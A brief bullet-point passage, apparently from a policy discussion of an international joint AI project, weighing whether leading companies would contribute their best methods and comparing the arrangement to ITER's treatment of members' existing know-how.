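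- Companies might not want to bring their best methods into a project that would pass most of them to several governments. The project could let them keep what they already had, as ITER does. But today's leading companies already have much of the know-how that members would be joining to get.
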